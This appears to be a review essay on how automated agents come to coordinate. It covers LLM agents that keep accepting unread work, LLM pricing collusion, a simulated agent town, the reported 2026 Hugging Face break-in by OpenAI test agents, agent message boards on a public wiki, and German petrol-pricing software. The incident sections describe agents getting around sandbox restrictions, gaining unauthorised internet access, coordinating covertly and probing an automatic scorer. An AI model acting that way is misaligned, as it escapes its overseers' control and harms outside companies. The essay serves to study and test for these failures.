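Pairs that had never received a reward never accepted jointly, so the reward was necessary to start the habit but not to keep it going. Under the unexplained penalty, accepting unread work earns 10p − 10 points on average, which is never above zero, while rejecting it earns 10(1 − p), which is never below zero. Two of the three models still accepted almost every time, although they had only four episodes in which to notice the change.

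Wiping both agents' memory ended the habit in every pair, while deleting only one part of it often did not. The private reflections predict the start of the habit well but mattered little for keeping it going. Where the habit is stored also differs between models. GPT-6-Luna followed the rule again when its past chat was deleted, but DeepSeek continued the habit no matter which single part was deleted. An operator who clears only the chat logs might therefore end the habit in one model but not in another.

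Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a copy that had no memory. With the reward stopped, the new agent never accepted unread work, so joint acceptance ended. But the original agent still accepted it in 73 percent of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent for DeepSeek and 56 percent for Gemini. Its behaviour didn't depend on a particular partner, unlike that of the Q-learners that Eschenbaum and colleagues paired with new rivals.

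When the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept too. Within five episodes, two joint acceptances had occurred in 15 of 30 runs for GPT-6-Luna and 13 of 15 for Gemini, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 when both agents were fresh. For DeepSeek, this happened in every run, whether or not one agent was experienced. The habit also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer ran on a different model. A tester who examines only fresh pairs would therefore underestimate how quickly the problem can appear when a new agent joins an experienced one.

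The most effective remedy was to lift the limit on messages, which made the rule possible to follow. When Cahyono did this and planted faulty work, experienced agents read the logs and accepted the work in only 2 of 135 cases, while fresh agents never accepted it. So the experienced agents had learned to treat a summary as good enough when they couldn't get the log, rather than becoming careless in general.

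Smaller follow-up tests with GPT-6-Luna show that these results depend on the set-up. Over ten episodes without a reward, five pairs of agents with access to their full history jointly accepted 72 percent of the time, with no decline from the first five episodes to the last five. When the agents could remember only their last five episodes, the rate was 24 percent in the first half and zero in the second. Cahyono also tested only five pairs on database tasks, where joint acceptance nearly ended once the agents learned that the reward had stopped. The main results also cover only pairs that formed the habit within ten episodes, and slower pairs might give it up more easily.

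### Fragile prices and persistent habits

Keppo and colleagues reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that coordination between language-model agents is fragile. They tested sellers running on a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 in Calvano's market, ten times per condition. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5 percent of the lowest price for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds.

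Two patient sellers ended with prices 22 percent above the competitive level. The increase was only 10 percent when one seller was instructed to care only about current profit, and 7 percent when one could not see its rival's past prices. When a language-model seller was paired with a trained Q-learner, the pair never met the stopping rule, and their prices ended 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level. When one seller was a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model, prices ended almost as high as with two large models, but the sellers took much longer to align.

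Keppo and colleagues also conclude that collusion breaks up as the number of sellers grows. However, they measure every price increase from 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, even though the competitive price is lower with more sellers. The table shows the increases recalculated from the competitive price for each number of sellers, and the reported times minus the 100 stable rounds.

| Sellers | Rounds before prices aligned | Final price | Competitive price | Increase as reported | Increase recalculated |
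|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 95 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | about 108 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | about 442 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | not within 1,000 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% |

By this measure, three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for a market of their size. Four sellers raised prices by about the same percentage as two sellers did. Even the five sellers that never aligned their prices charged well above the competitive level, so the evidence that having more sellers is enough to protect customers is weaker than it first appears. Larger groups did take longer to align their prices, which matters for a test that waits for prices to match.

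Waiting for prices to converge would also make the harm seem to start later than it did. In one run with a large and a small model, the two prices averaged 1.82 and 1.89 over the first 344 rounds, then settled at around 1.75 and 1.80. Customers were paying far more than the competitive price long before prices settled. Calvano's Q-learners showed a milder form of the same pattern.

Most of the conflict between the "fragile" and "sticky" findings is explained by what each study changed. Keppo and colleagues varied who was in the market from the start, and a seller that charges a high price loses customers if its rival doesn't do the same. Cahyono changed the conditions after a habit had formed, in a game where, before the change, each agent benefited from accepting unread work whatever the other did. A high price may not survive the loss of a partner, even though a habit of that kind can.

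Cahyono also tried to test persistence in a pricing market, with five pairs of GPT-6-Luna sellers. In three pairs, both sellers had charged prices near the monopoly level at least twice by periods 13 to 23. Replacing one seller then moved prices out of that range in 21 of 30 periods, but upward, because the newcomers opened near the highest price the prompt allowed. Since new sellers did not start at a competitive price, the experiment could not distinguish a remembered habit of charging high prices from a default tendency to do so.

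### How far these runs reach

If sellers set prices hourly, Lee's 200 periods cover just over eight days, and the 1,000 rounds of Keppo and colleagues cover about six weeks. Lee's sellers see only 20 past periods and at most 80 words of notes, and those of Keppo and colleagues see only 100 past rounds and their own latest plan. A habit that built up over months of records, as the acceptance of unread work builds up over episodes, would have little chance to appear. Longer runs with whole populations of agents give such habits more chance to develop.

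The markets are also simple. Costs and customers' preferences never change, no seller enters or leaves partway through a main run, and the models' weights stay fixed. A real pricing agent may also see news, sales reports and messages from its owner, any of which could help or hinder coordination.

The models soon go out of date, and Lee expects the ranking of the four models not to last. Results can also change greatly with the model. When Keppo and colleagues repeated their test of two patient sellers with GPT-5 mini, the average price was 2.31 instead of 1.80, far above the monopoly price of 1.93. If both sellers charged exactly 2.31, their profit gain would be only about 0.14. An instruction to avoid collusion brought the price down to 1.04, just above cost. Each average price comes from only five runs, but the differences between the averages are far larger than the variation between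 runs.

A firm that changes the model behind its agent therefore needs a new test. Starting that test with an empty memory may not be enough, because firms will often want to keep the agent's records when they upgrade the model. Cahyono always continued a history with the model that had produced it, so it remains open whether a new model would adopt a habit from the old model's notes.

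## Long multi-agent runs and incidents of 2026

Laboratory studies of language-model agents usually put fewer than ten of them on one small task. In 2026, a simulated town, a break-in at a technology company and thousands of posts on a public wiki also provided evidence about agents that stayed in contact for days or weeks. None of these agents set prices, but the records show how soon they began to act together and what a shorter or smaller test would have missed.

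### Fifteen days in a simulated town

The company Emergence AI built *Emergence World* as a town with more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station. Its weather and news come from the real world. Agents choose among more than 120 tools and keep memories and diaries. They spend credits to recharge their energy, and die if it reaches zero. A proposal that wins 70 percent of the vote can change the town's rules. Theft, violence and arson are against the rules, but the agents have tools for all three.

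The researchers ran five versions of the town for 15 days, each starting with ten agents. In four versions, all ten agents ran on a single model, with a different model in each version. The fifth mixed the four models.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Voting | Crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Moderate | Rising to the end |
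| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | A few proposals | Many, until the agents died |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | None | Few |
| All four models | 3 | The most votes, with approval near 55% | Rising, then levelling off |

The researchers also gave each town a label, such as "stability" or "collapse". They define collapse as fewer than half of the agents still operating before the 15 days end. The GPT-5-mini town and the mixed town both meet this definition, but the researchers labelled them "dysfunction" and "complexity". The survival figures are therefore a better basis for comparison than the labels.

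### Whether the first week predicts the rest

According to the researchers, the towns' crime counts diverged within the first week, and the end states were essentially fixed by then. They conclude that it looks feasible to predict long-run outcomes from a short early period. If so, testers could stop a run after a week.

A language model classified every action in every town, and the table shows the daily running total of actions it flagged as violations. These totals allow a rough check, but they include failed attempts and false alarms, so only large differences are meaningful.

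| Town | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 10 | Last day | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 2 | 29 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 23 | inactive | 23 | 0 |
| Mixed | 5 | 127 | 248 | 600 | 3 |
| Gemini | 14 | 249 | 504 | 1,018 | 10 |
| Grok | 51 | 414 | inactive | 414 | 0 |

(The counts cover 17 calendar dates instead of 15. They also show flags in the Grok town up to the sixth date, although the text has all its agents dead within four days.)

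The first-week flag count does not predict survival. The towns with 0 and 249 flags kept all their agents, while the towns with 23 and 127 lost most or all of theirs. Activity in the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns had ended by about the end of the first week, so the outcome fell within the period meant to predict it.

In the other three towns, a lot happened after the first week. At its average daily rate from that week, the mixed town would have ended with about 310 flags, but it ended with 600. The Gemini town would have ended with about 600, but it ended with 1,018. The mixed town's count jumped by 162 on the eleventh day and almost stopped rising after the fifteenth.

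The Claude town had no flags until the tenth day. The researchers checked its 29 flags against the town's records and confirmed 18 as deception, more than in any other town. In most of these, agents begged for credits while falsely claiming to have none. The other 11 flags came from two experiments in which agents agreed to spread false claims to see how the others would react. These experiments are the closest thing to harmful coordination in that town, and a one-week test would have missed them. However, the 29 flags come from only about six episodes, because a lie told to five agents counts as five flags.

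The evidence for early prediction is also limited because there are so few runs. The researchers ran each town "several times", without giving a number, and report one run of each. They say that a town's broad behaviour was the same every time. But if every run of a given population ends the same way, knowing which models are in the town predicts the outcome as well as watching any early part of the run does. To show that the first week adds information, the researchers would need repeated runs of one population that ended differently. Lee's pricing experiment, with 20 runs per market, allowed this comparison.

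With five towns, an indicator can easily match survival perfectly by chance. Two towns kept all ten agents and three did not. An indicator unrelated to survival would place the two surviving towns at the top or bottom of its ranking one time in five. The researchers track eleven indicators. If all eleven were unrelated to survival and to each other, there would be a 91 percent chance that at least one separated the towns perfectly.

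The result of a run can also depend on very few agents. In the mixed town, two agents committed 216 of the 237 recorded crimes. Both ran on Gemini, but a third Gemini agent committed only three. One agent running on Claude broke no rules in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town it broke rules three times, all on the tenth day, after another agent had burned down its home twice. A tester who watched only the all-Claude town, or only the first week of the mixed town, would have recorded this agent as harmless.

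### From the first message to the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI intended each to work alone. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

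According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the events began two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in a training run could not complete its task and tried to get around its restrictions. On 12 May, another agent left a message asking other agents for help, and from the next day others found such messages and added their own. By 26 May, agents had gained unauthorised internet access, partly by using shared information. Around that time, an internal team noticed the messages and instances of the access.

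On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym took control of an internal system. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that it could continue. An outage on 4 July led to a fuller investigation. OpenAI then tightened its controls, erased the old messages and allowed the evaluations to resume on 7 July.

The table follows METR's timeline from the start of the first agents in its data. All times are approximate and in UTC.

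| Time | Hours since start | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July, 21:00 | 0 | First agents start |
| 8 July, 17:00 | 20 | Some agents are exchanging messages |
| 8 July, 23:00 | 26 | First message on the main message board |
| 9 July, 02:00 | 29 | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| 9 July, 05:00 | 32 | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
| 11 July, 04:40 | 80 | Attack on Hugging Face begins |
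| 11 July, 16:00 | 91 | Most messages concern the attack |
| 12 July, 01:30 | 100 | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop at once |

The attack came about 54 hours after the first message on the main board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Agents switched to attacking quickly, and of those that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part in it. METR does not know why so many agents stopped on 12 July, but suspects that an outside process shut them down. If so, the board might have grown further if the run had continued.

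Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

### The test that would have revealed it

A one-day test starting at the restart would have caught some early messages but ended before the main board existed. A three-day test would have shown a busy board but no attack on Hugging Face, and a four-day test would have included the start of the attack. However, OpenAI reports that the research agents behind the July board had been trained when agents already had a message board and internet access. Erasing the messages did not undo that training. A test of an earlier version of the agents might have taken longer to show the same behaviour, or might not have shown it at all.

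The number of agents matters as much as the time. METR says only that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands. METR knows of two boards that agents started separately on 8 July, so if there were 20,000 agents, that would mean one founder per 10,000. At that rate, a test with ten agents would include a founder one time in 1,000, and a test with 1,000 agents about one time in ten. The true rate is probably higher, because an agent that might have started a board can join an existing one instead.

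Joining was much more common than founding. If there were 20,000 agents, 6 percent of them used the board, and a tester who read 50 complete transcripts chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one agent that used it. With 50,000 agents, the chance would be 70 percent. Many transcripts run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so reading 50 is a lot of work, but far less than running the whole evaluation again. A tester with only a few dozen agents could also plant a first message and see which agents answer, instead of waiting for a rare founder.

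The choice of tasks matters too. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat, and then discovered the other agents, usually had impossible tasks. A longer test with only solvable tasks might never have produced a board.

In this case, though, OpenAI ran a large enough test for long enough. It also had warnings on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, and it concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The incident is therefore stronger evidence of a failure to act on test results than of a test that was too short.

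### Where the two accounts differ

METR and OpenAI describe the agents' motives differently. OpenAI writes that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked and were less interested in stealing answers, since many of them already considered their tasks impossible. METR's version would be more worrying for testers, because keeping answers out of reach would not remove the motive and many other evaluations use automatic scorers.

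OpenAI limited METR's account to the period from 26 June to 13 July, so OpenAI is the only source for the events of May and for a later compromise of its own infrastructure. METR's team spent six days on site and had about 1,300 transcripts, which it estimates cover a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. It relied on AI agents to read most of this material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR says it cannot rule out that they misled it.

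OpenAI was investigating its own failure, and METR did not check OpenAI's report. OpenAI stresses that a research prototype not intended for release caused most of the activity and that the tests ran without the safeguards used in its products. These are good reasons not to apply the July participation rates to deployed agents. But METR attributes about 5 percent of the agents in the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, so the behaviour was not confined to the prototype.

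### Weeks of posts on a public wiki

On 4 September 2026, a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective reported that agents had been using a little-visited German wiki to help each other with their tasks. The agents posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) puts the period at roughly two months. According to Murtuza's *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a volunteer moderator discovered the posts on 2 June and spent weeks deleting them. The public report came 94 days after that discovery.

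The agents identified themselves as OpenAI models working on timed web-research questions. Murtuza notes that the investigators did not know whether these questions were part of training or an evaluation. They treat the posts as separate from the Hugging Face attack. Still, several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved in the attack had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. If the wiki agents were also OpenAI's, the tendency was not limited to cybersecurity tasks.

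The counts are incomplete. Fortune (2026) later reported that within a week the same group had identified twelve more websites with similar activity. The number of agents is also uncertain, because an agent can use several names or share a name with other agents.

The published accounts do not show when each agent started, so the chronology does not give a clean onset time. An agent working on a timed question may be active only briefly, but its posts remain for the next agent to find, which is a problem for repeated tests. In Cahyono's experiments, wiping both agents' memories ended their habit of accepting unread work. Here, an agent could start with an empty memory and still pick up the practice from the wiki. Two runs are therefore independent only if the tester wipes the agents' memories and resets everything else they can write to.

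### Counting agents that influence each other

Murtuza's statistical analysis of the wiki's records covers 14,591 edits to 4,579 pages under 3,103 identities. Like the investigators, Murtuza uses "collusion" to mean any cooperation that gives agents an advantage their developers did not intend, which is broader than the sense used here.

To look for coordination, Murtuza counted the pairs of edits that two different agents made to the same page within 24 hours. He then shuffled the agents' names among the edits 2,000 times and recounted after each shuffle. If agents coordinated by editing the same pages at about the same time, the real records should contain more such pairs than the shuffled ones.

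In the first attempt, Murtuza accidentally kept only mixed pairs, meaning pairs from different agents, before running the test. All 2,286,667 pairs in the real records were therefore mixed, and no shuffle could produce more. The test gave a p-value of about 0.0005, which seemed to show strong coordination. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if only chance were at work.) Murtuza noticed the mistake because the number of mixed pairs equaled the total.

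The corrected analysis left out eight very busy pages and all agents with fewer than five edits. Of the remaining 27,162 pairs, 88.6 percent were mixed, compared with about 99.8 percent if the 606 remaining agents had all edited equally often and at random. Agents thus followed their own edits with another more often than expected by chance, probably because many built up a page over several edits in a row. The reported p-value of 0.0009995 is the smallest that a two-sided test with 2,000 shuffles can produce, so it shows that the pattern is unlikely to be chance but does not measure its strength.

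This does not mean the agents failed to cooperate. Nearly a third of the edits analysed, 4,320 in all, contained wording typical of messages to other agents. An earlier search for general words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33. A tester who looks only at the timing of agents' actions, or searches only for obvious words, could miss cooperation that is clear from reading the posts.

Murtuza also found that pages received on average 0.6 fewer edits in the week after a deletion than in the week before (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁷). He suggests that deletion discouraged further activity, but part of the drop is unavoidable because somebody has to write a page before the moderator can delete it, and a moderator who deletes new posts will usually arrive just after a burst of editing. The p-value was also calculated by treating thousands of deletions as independent observations, although many were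 part of one long struggle between the same moderator and the same group of agents.

Murtuza warns that records like these are not independent. Just ten edits to one page within a day produce 45 pairs. When he added back the eight busiest pages, the number of pairs rose from 27,162 to 556,513, so those pages accounted for 95 percent of the total. Shuffling names does not fully correct for this dependence, and Murtuza recommends a stricter method for future work.

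The Hugging Face figures have the same problem. The 700 agents that joined the attack can't be counted as separate observations of how an agent behaves when it finds such a board, because they were all reading the same one and some acted on assignments from the same coordinators. The July evaluation is closer to a single run for estimating how often a large group of agents would end up attacking an outside company. The earlier episodes in May and June add less evidence than two independent runs would, because the July agents had learned from the same period of training.

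## Evidence from petrol stations and other real markets

German petrol stations have to report every price change to a public database within a minute. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these detailed records to study pricing software that became widely available in Germany in 2017. They found that adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors and, in markets with two or three stations, only if every station adopted. A 2021 version of the study by Assad and colleagues also reports that margins rose about a year after adoption, and suggests that the software needed this time to learn to collude.

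### How the researchers dated adoption

No public record shows which stations bought pricing software or when, so the researchers inferred this from prices between January 2016 and December 2018. They expected software to change how often a station changes its price, how large the changes are and how quickly the station reacts to its nearest rival. They looked for a structural break in each measure, meaning a week in which it shifts to a new level.

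Suppose a station changes its price 6, 7, 6, 7, 9, 10, 9 and 10 times a day in eight successive weeks. The test splits the record at some week, fits a separate average to each side and asks how much better this fits than a single average:

F = (fall in squared errors) / (remaining squared errors / 6)

With a single average of 8 for all the weeks, the squared errors add up to 20. With separate averages before and after the start of week five, they add up to 2, so F is 18 / (2/6) = 54, where 6 is the number of weeks minus the two averages. Splitting a week earlier or later gives an F of 12, so week five is the best candidate for the break.

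The researchers repeated this for every week except those in the first and last 15 percent of the record, and controlled for the price of crude oil. The largest of about 110 such statistics will often be high by chance, so they required it to exceed 8.68, rather than the roughly 3.9 required when testing a single known date.

Even with this stricter threshold, 12,919 of the 13,022 stations tested had a significant break in the number of price changes. The researchers therefore counted a station as an adopter only if its best-candidate breaks in at least two of the three measures came within four weeks of each other. This left 3,323 stations, about a fifth of those in the data. More than half of their adoption dates fall in the spring or summer of 2017, when the software was coming onto the market, which supports the method.

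But some breaks will coincide by accident. If a station's break dates were unrelated and spread evenly over the 110 weeks, two dates would fall within four weeks of each other about 8 percent of the time. With three dates, at least two would be that close about 23 percent of the time, though fewer than half of the stations had the nearby rival needed for the third measure. Under these assumptions, chance alone could produce up to about 1,900 apparent adopters, so a sizeable share of the 3,323 may never have bought the software.

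Clark and Ershov's (2023) summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, reports that the accepted version of the study replaced one measure, the size of price changes, with two others, reactions to crude oil prices and to the weather. That version required breaks in two of its four measures and still classified about 20 percent of stations as adopters.

### Headquarters' decisions as an instrument

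Adopters differ from other stations in that they face more competition, for example, and may be better managed, so a simple comparison of margins would mix the effect of the software with these differences. The researchers therefore used an instrument, a variable that affects whether a station adopts and affects its margins only through adoption. Their instrument was the share of the brand's other stations that had already adopted, which they took as a sign that headquarters supported the software with training or subsidies.

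The method first predicts each station's adoption from this share, then relates margins to the predicted adoption. A share 10 percentage points higher made a station about 6.5 points more likely to adopt. The manager of one station has little influence on the rest of the brand, so the method removes much of the problem. It fails if a brand's headquarters changes its pricing policy at the same time as it introduces the software.

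For markets with two stations, the instrument for joint adoption is the product of the two brands' shares. None of the five largest brands had a share above 40 percent, so the product for two stations from these brands never exceeded 0.16. The estimated effect of both stations adopting is therefore extrapolated from fairly small differences.

### The effect on margins

The table shows the 2021 estimates in cents per litre. Margins are measured over the wholesale price and averaged a little over 8 cents without adoption. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

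| Who adopted | Change in margin | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any station | +0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| The only station in its postcode | +0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| A station with competitors in its postcode | +0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| One of two stations in a postcode | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Both stations in a postcode | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

An increase of 3.2 cents per litre raises the average margin by 38 percent, or €1.60 on 50 litres of petrol. The interval around the 38 percent estimate is wide, from about 10 to 66 percent, partly because only about 100 postcodes had two adopting stations.

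The estimate for local monopolies is not significantly different from zero, but its confidence interval includes the 0.9 cents found for stations with competitors, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears. The contrast between one and two adopters in the same type of market is better evidence that the software weakened competition. If the software only forecast demand or costs more accurately, a single adopter should have gained too.

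Other accounts of the study give different percentages for markets where all stations adopted. In the first version, Assad and colleagues (2020) found 3.4 cents, or roughly 30 percent. This is slightly more in cents than the 2021 result but a smaller percentage, because the first version measured margins over the price of crude oil, which makes the starting margins larger. The 28 percent that Bichler and colleagues cite also appears in a 2020 working paper listed under Assad. Clark and Ershov give almost 40 percent for the accepted version. A notice for a talk by Ershov from MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gives 30 percent for markets with two or three stations.

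### When margins began to rise

The 2021 version divides the time after both stations adopted into three parts. The table shows the changes in margins, in cents per litre, and in two kinds of behaviour, in percentage points. "Matching" means one station cuts its price within five minutes of a cut by the other. "Undercutting" is the share of days on which the station that usually charges more is the cheaper one.

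| Time since both adopted | Margin | 95% confidence interval | Matching | Undercutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | +0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 | +6 | −3 |
| 7 to 12 months | +1.2 | 0.0 to 2.4 | +8 | −6 |
| More than 12 months | +3.9 | 0.4 to 7.4 | +23 | −21 |

Assad and colleagues conclude that margins did not start to rise until about a year after adoption, but their estimates show only that the increase before then was not statistically significant at the 95 percent level. Their best estimate is positive in the first six months and twice as high in the next six. The jump from 1.2 to 3.9 cents is also uncertain. If the two estimates were independent, the difference would be only about 1.4 times its standard error. The data are therefore compatible with either a sudden increase after a year or a steady one that began almost immediately.

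The late estimates may also be too high. One is that undercutting fell by 21 points, which is impossible because it happened on only about 10 percent of days in markets without adopters. Although the interval around this estimate includes possible values, an impossible best estimate is a reason not to take the 3.9 cents too literally.

Matching rose significantly within the first six months, before the increase in margins became clear. Some of this rise follows from how the researchers identified adopters, because a change in reaction time was one of the three signs they looked for. But the stations became faster only in response to price cuts, and they did not become more likely to follow price increases. A seller that expects its rival to match a cut within minutes has little reason to make one, so this pattern could sustain collusion. It would also occur if the software were built to match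 lower prices.

### Other explanations for the delay

Assad and colleagues argue that if the software had failed to learn to compete, margins would have been high immediately and might then have fallen, whereas if it had to learn to collude, margins would have changed little at first and risen later, as they did in the data. This counts against a failure to learn to compete, but several other alternatives to collusion would also produce a gradual increase.

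Errors in dating adoption are one possible explanation for the lower early estimates. If the full increase of 3.9 cents arrives as soon as software sets both prices, those estimates would mean that software was setting both prices in about 15 percent of the supposed adopter markets during the first six months, and in 31 percent during the next six. Errors of a few weeks could not produce such low shares. A station would lower them if it had a coincidental break in 2017 but bought the software in 2018, or if it tried the software for part of the day before relying on it fully.

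Adoption was also gradual across stations. The records end in December 2018, so the last row of the table can include only markets where both stations had adopted by the end of 2017, while the first two rows also include markets that adopted in 2018. If early adopters had more to gain, margins would seem to rise with time even if no individual market changed after its first month. Following the same markets through all three periods would help to rule this out.

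Gradual adoption may matter across postcode boundaries too. The average station is 1.4 kilometres from its nearest competitor, so two stations that share a postcode could also compete with a nearby third station in another postcode. If margins rise only when all local competitors adopt, they might not rise until that third station does. The researchers obtained similar overall results using one-kilometre circles as markets, but a competitor just outside the circle raises the same problem.

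People may also have changed how the software worked. Owners can set a minimum price or tell the program to defend their market share. One vendor says that 80 to 90 percent of owners leave the default operation alone. If owners decide independently, at least one owner would still intervene in 19 to 36 percent of two-station markets. A headquarters could also change the settings for many stations at once. The delay might then be the time managers needed to trust the software or to notice that lower prices were not bringing in more customers.

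It is unclear whether the software learned by experimenting. The most detailed public description of a petrol-pricing program comes from a Danish company, a2i Systems. Its program collects prices, sales and traffic data, uses a neural network to predict the results of different prices, and sets a price. The description does not mention experimenting. Assad and colleagues note a theoretical result from 1990 that sellers who learn only from rivals' past behaviour and choose the best price for the current period cannot reach a collusive equilibrium.

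Accounts differ on whether German stations used this program. Harrington (2024) writes that they adopted it widely, and a German trade magazine advertised it in 2017, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active in the German market. The researchers recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software. A census that recorded purchase dates and settings would help distinguish most of these explanations.

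A program that only forecasts demand could still raise prices slowly. Once two competing stations match each other's price cuts within minutes, a lower price attracts few extra customers. The program's forecasts would reflect this only as new sales data accumulated, and higher prices would then appear more profitable. The program would have learned how customers respond to its prices, which depends on how its rival reacts, without learning to punish the rival. A tester who looked for exploration or deliberate retaliation might miss this.

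### Comparison with simulated sellers

Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from an average of about six changes a day to nine, or about 3,300 a year. At one period per price change, the 850,000 periods that Calvano's Q-learners typically needed would take more than 250 years, and Frick's 50,000 periods would take 15 years. The 5,000 periods of the PPO sellers would take 18 months, which is closer to the German delay, but those sellers charged high prices without punishing anyone. Most of the language-model markets that settled in Lee's experiment would have settled in less than four days.

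Assad and colleagues obtain a closer match with Calvano's simulations by assuming that a period lasts a few minutes. They observe that the simulated profits change little for over 500,000 periods, which is just under a year at one minute per period but almost five years at five minutes. A station learns little from one minute of sales, though training on past data could shorten the delay. Because the length of a period and the amount of prior training can be chosen so freely, the agreement between the simulated and observed delays is weak evidence that the same process caused both.

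### Human sellers also took years

Human sellers can also take a long time to coordinate. Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, analysed 15 years of prices from every petrol station in one city and found that stations gradually moved from one pricing pattern to another over three years. The dominant firms led price increases and experimented with prices to create focal points, which are simple patterns that every seller can expect the others to follow.

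The city was Perth, Australia, according to Rahman (2016), who discussed an early version of the study. Prices there came to jump every Thursday and then fall by 2 cents a litre each day, and margins grew by up to 75 percent. Byrne and de Roos's 2016 draft identifies BP, the market leader, as the company that ran the price experiments. At one jump a week, the firms had only about 156 chances to practise in three years, far fewer than a Q-learner needs. People can recognise a pattern and guess its purpose after seeing it a few times.

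Byrne found another long delay in later research, presented in the University of Chicago seminar *Negotiating Coordination* (2026). Petrol retailers spent three years bargaining and fighting price wars before they reached stable coordination. They bargained by using prices on a shared data platform to make offers and counteroffers about how to divide profits. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, retailers in Melbourne coordinated through such a platform without speaking to each other, whereas Australian petrol cartels in the 1990s needed 40 to 45 phone calls.

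The Australian studies provide better evidence on timing than the German one because the researchers could watch the pricing pattern develop instead of inferring when a hidden technology arrived. They also show that managers without pricing software can take longer to coordinate than the German stations did. The year's delay in Germany is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the software was learning rather than the people using it.

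### Higher prices without long learning

Prices can also rise simply because one seller reacts faster than another. Brown and MacKay collected prices from five large online retailers, of which two could update prices weekly, one daily, and two hourly. As *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) explains, a slow seller knows that a faster rival can undercut it at any time, so it gains less from a low price and charges more. The fast seller charges a little less than the slow one, but more than the competitive price.

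For example, suppose two sellers of similar products have costs of €1 a unit, and each sells

10 − 2 × own price + rival's price

units. If they set prices at the same time, each charges €4 and earns €18, which is the competitive benchmark. Now let one seller update hourly and the other weekly. Whatever the slow seller charges, the fast seller's best price is €3 plus a quarter of that amount. Knowing this, the slow seller does best to charge €4.21, and the fast one responds with €4.05. They earn €18.08 and €18.65.

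These prices are above the competitive level but not collusive in the narrow sense. They can rise as soon as a retailer first sets a price with the difference in speed in mind. Brown and MacKay's evidence concerns how often retailers can update their prices, so it does not show when the increase began.

The German data do not fit this explanation well. Assad and colleagues found no significant change in margins at stations whose only local rival had adopted, although the difference in speed should have been greatest there.

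Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* reports that Amazon sellers who began to use repricing tools at first lowered their prices by about 17 percent, and that market prices fell by about 10 percent. The companies that sell these tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage competitors to follow. Musolff finds that these strategies succeed in raising prices.

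Fixed pricing rules can raise prices without any learning. Suppose two sellers start at €3, and each rule undercuts the other seller by 10 cents but never goes below €2. Prices fall to €2 and stay there. If one seller adds a rule to return to €3 whenever the price reaches €2, its rival follows with €2.90 and prices start falling again. The average price is then about €2.50. A test that covers only part of a descent would show only falling prices, as in a price war.

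Musolff's evidence on timing covers the fall in prices after adoption. When prices rise again depends on when a seller switches on the resetting rule, which is a business decision. Running the original software for longer would not reveal the effect of a rule that nobody has switched on yet.

### What a monitor would have seen

After three months, a regulator watching the German markets where both stations adopted in July 2017 could not have identified the adopters with the researchers' method, because the break would still have fallen in the last 15 percent of the record, which the test excludes. Even with a list of adopters, the regulator would probably have reported no clear change in margins. It might have noticed that stations were matching each other's price cuts more often, and taken this for stronger competition.

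After 12 months, the best estimate would have been an increase of about 1.2 cents, or 14 percent, for the second half of the year. The increase would narrowly have missed statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level. If the regulator had needed to rule out a harmful increase before it stopped monitoring, it would have had to continue, because the data were compatible with an increase of more than 2 cents.

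The study cannot show what the regulator would have found after 24 months, because its records end about 17 months after July 2017. Based on the estimate for the months after the first year, the regulator would probably have concluded that margins had risen. It would still not have known whether the software had learned to collude, or whether the increase would last.

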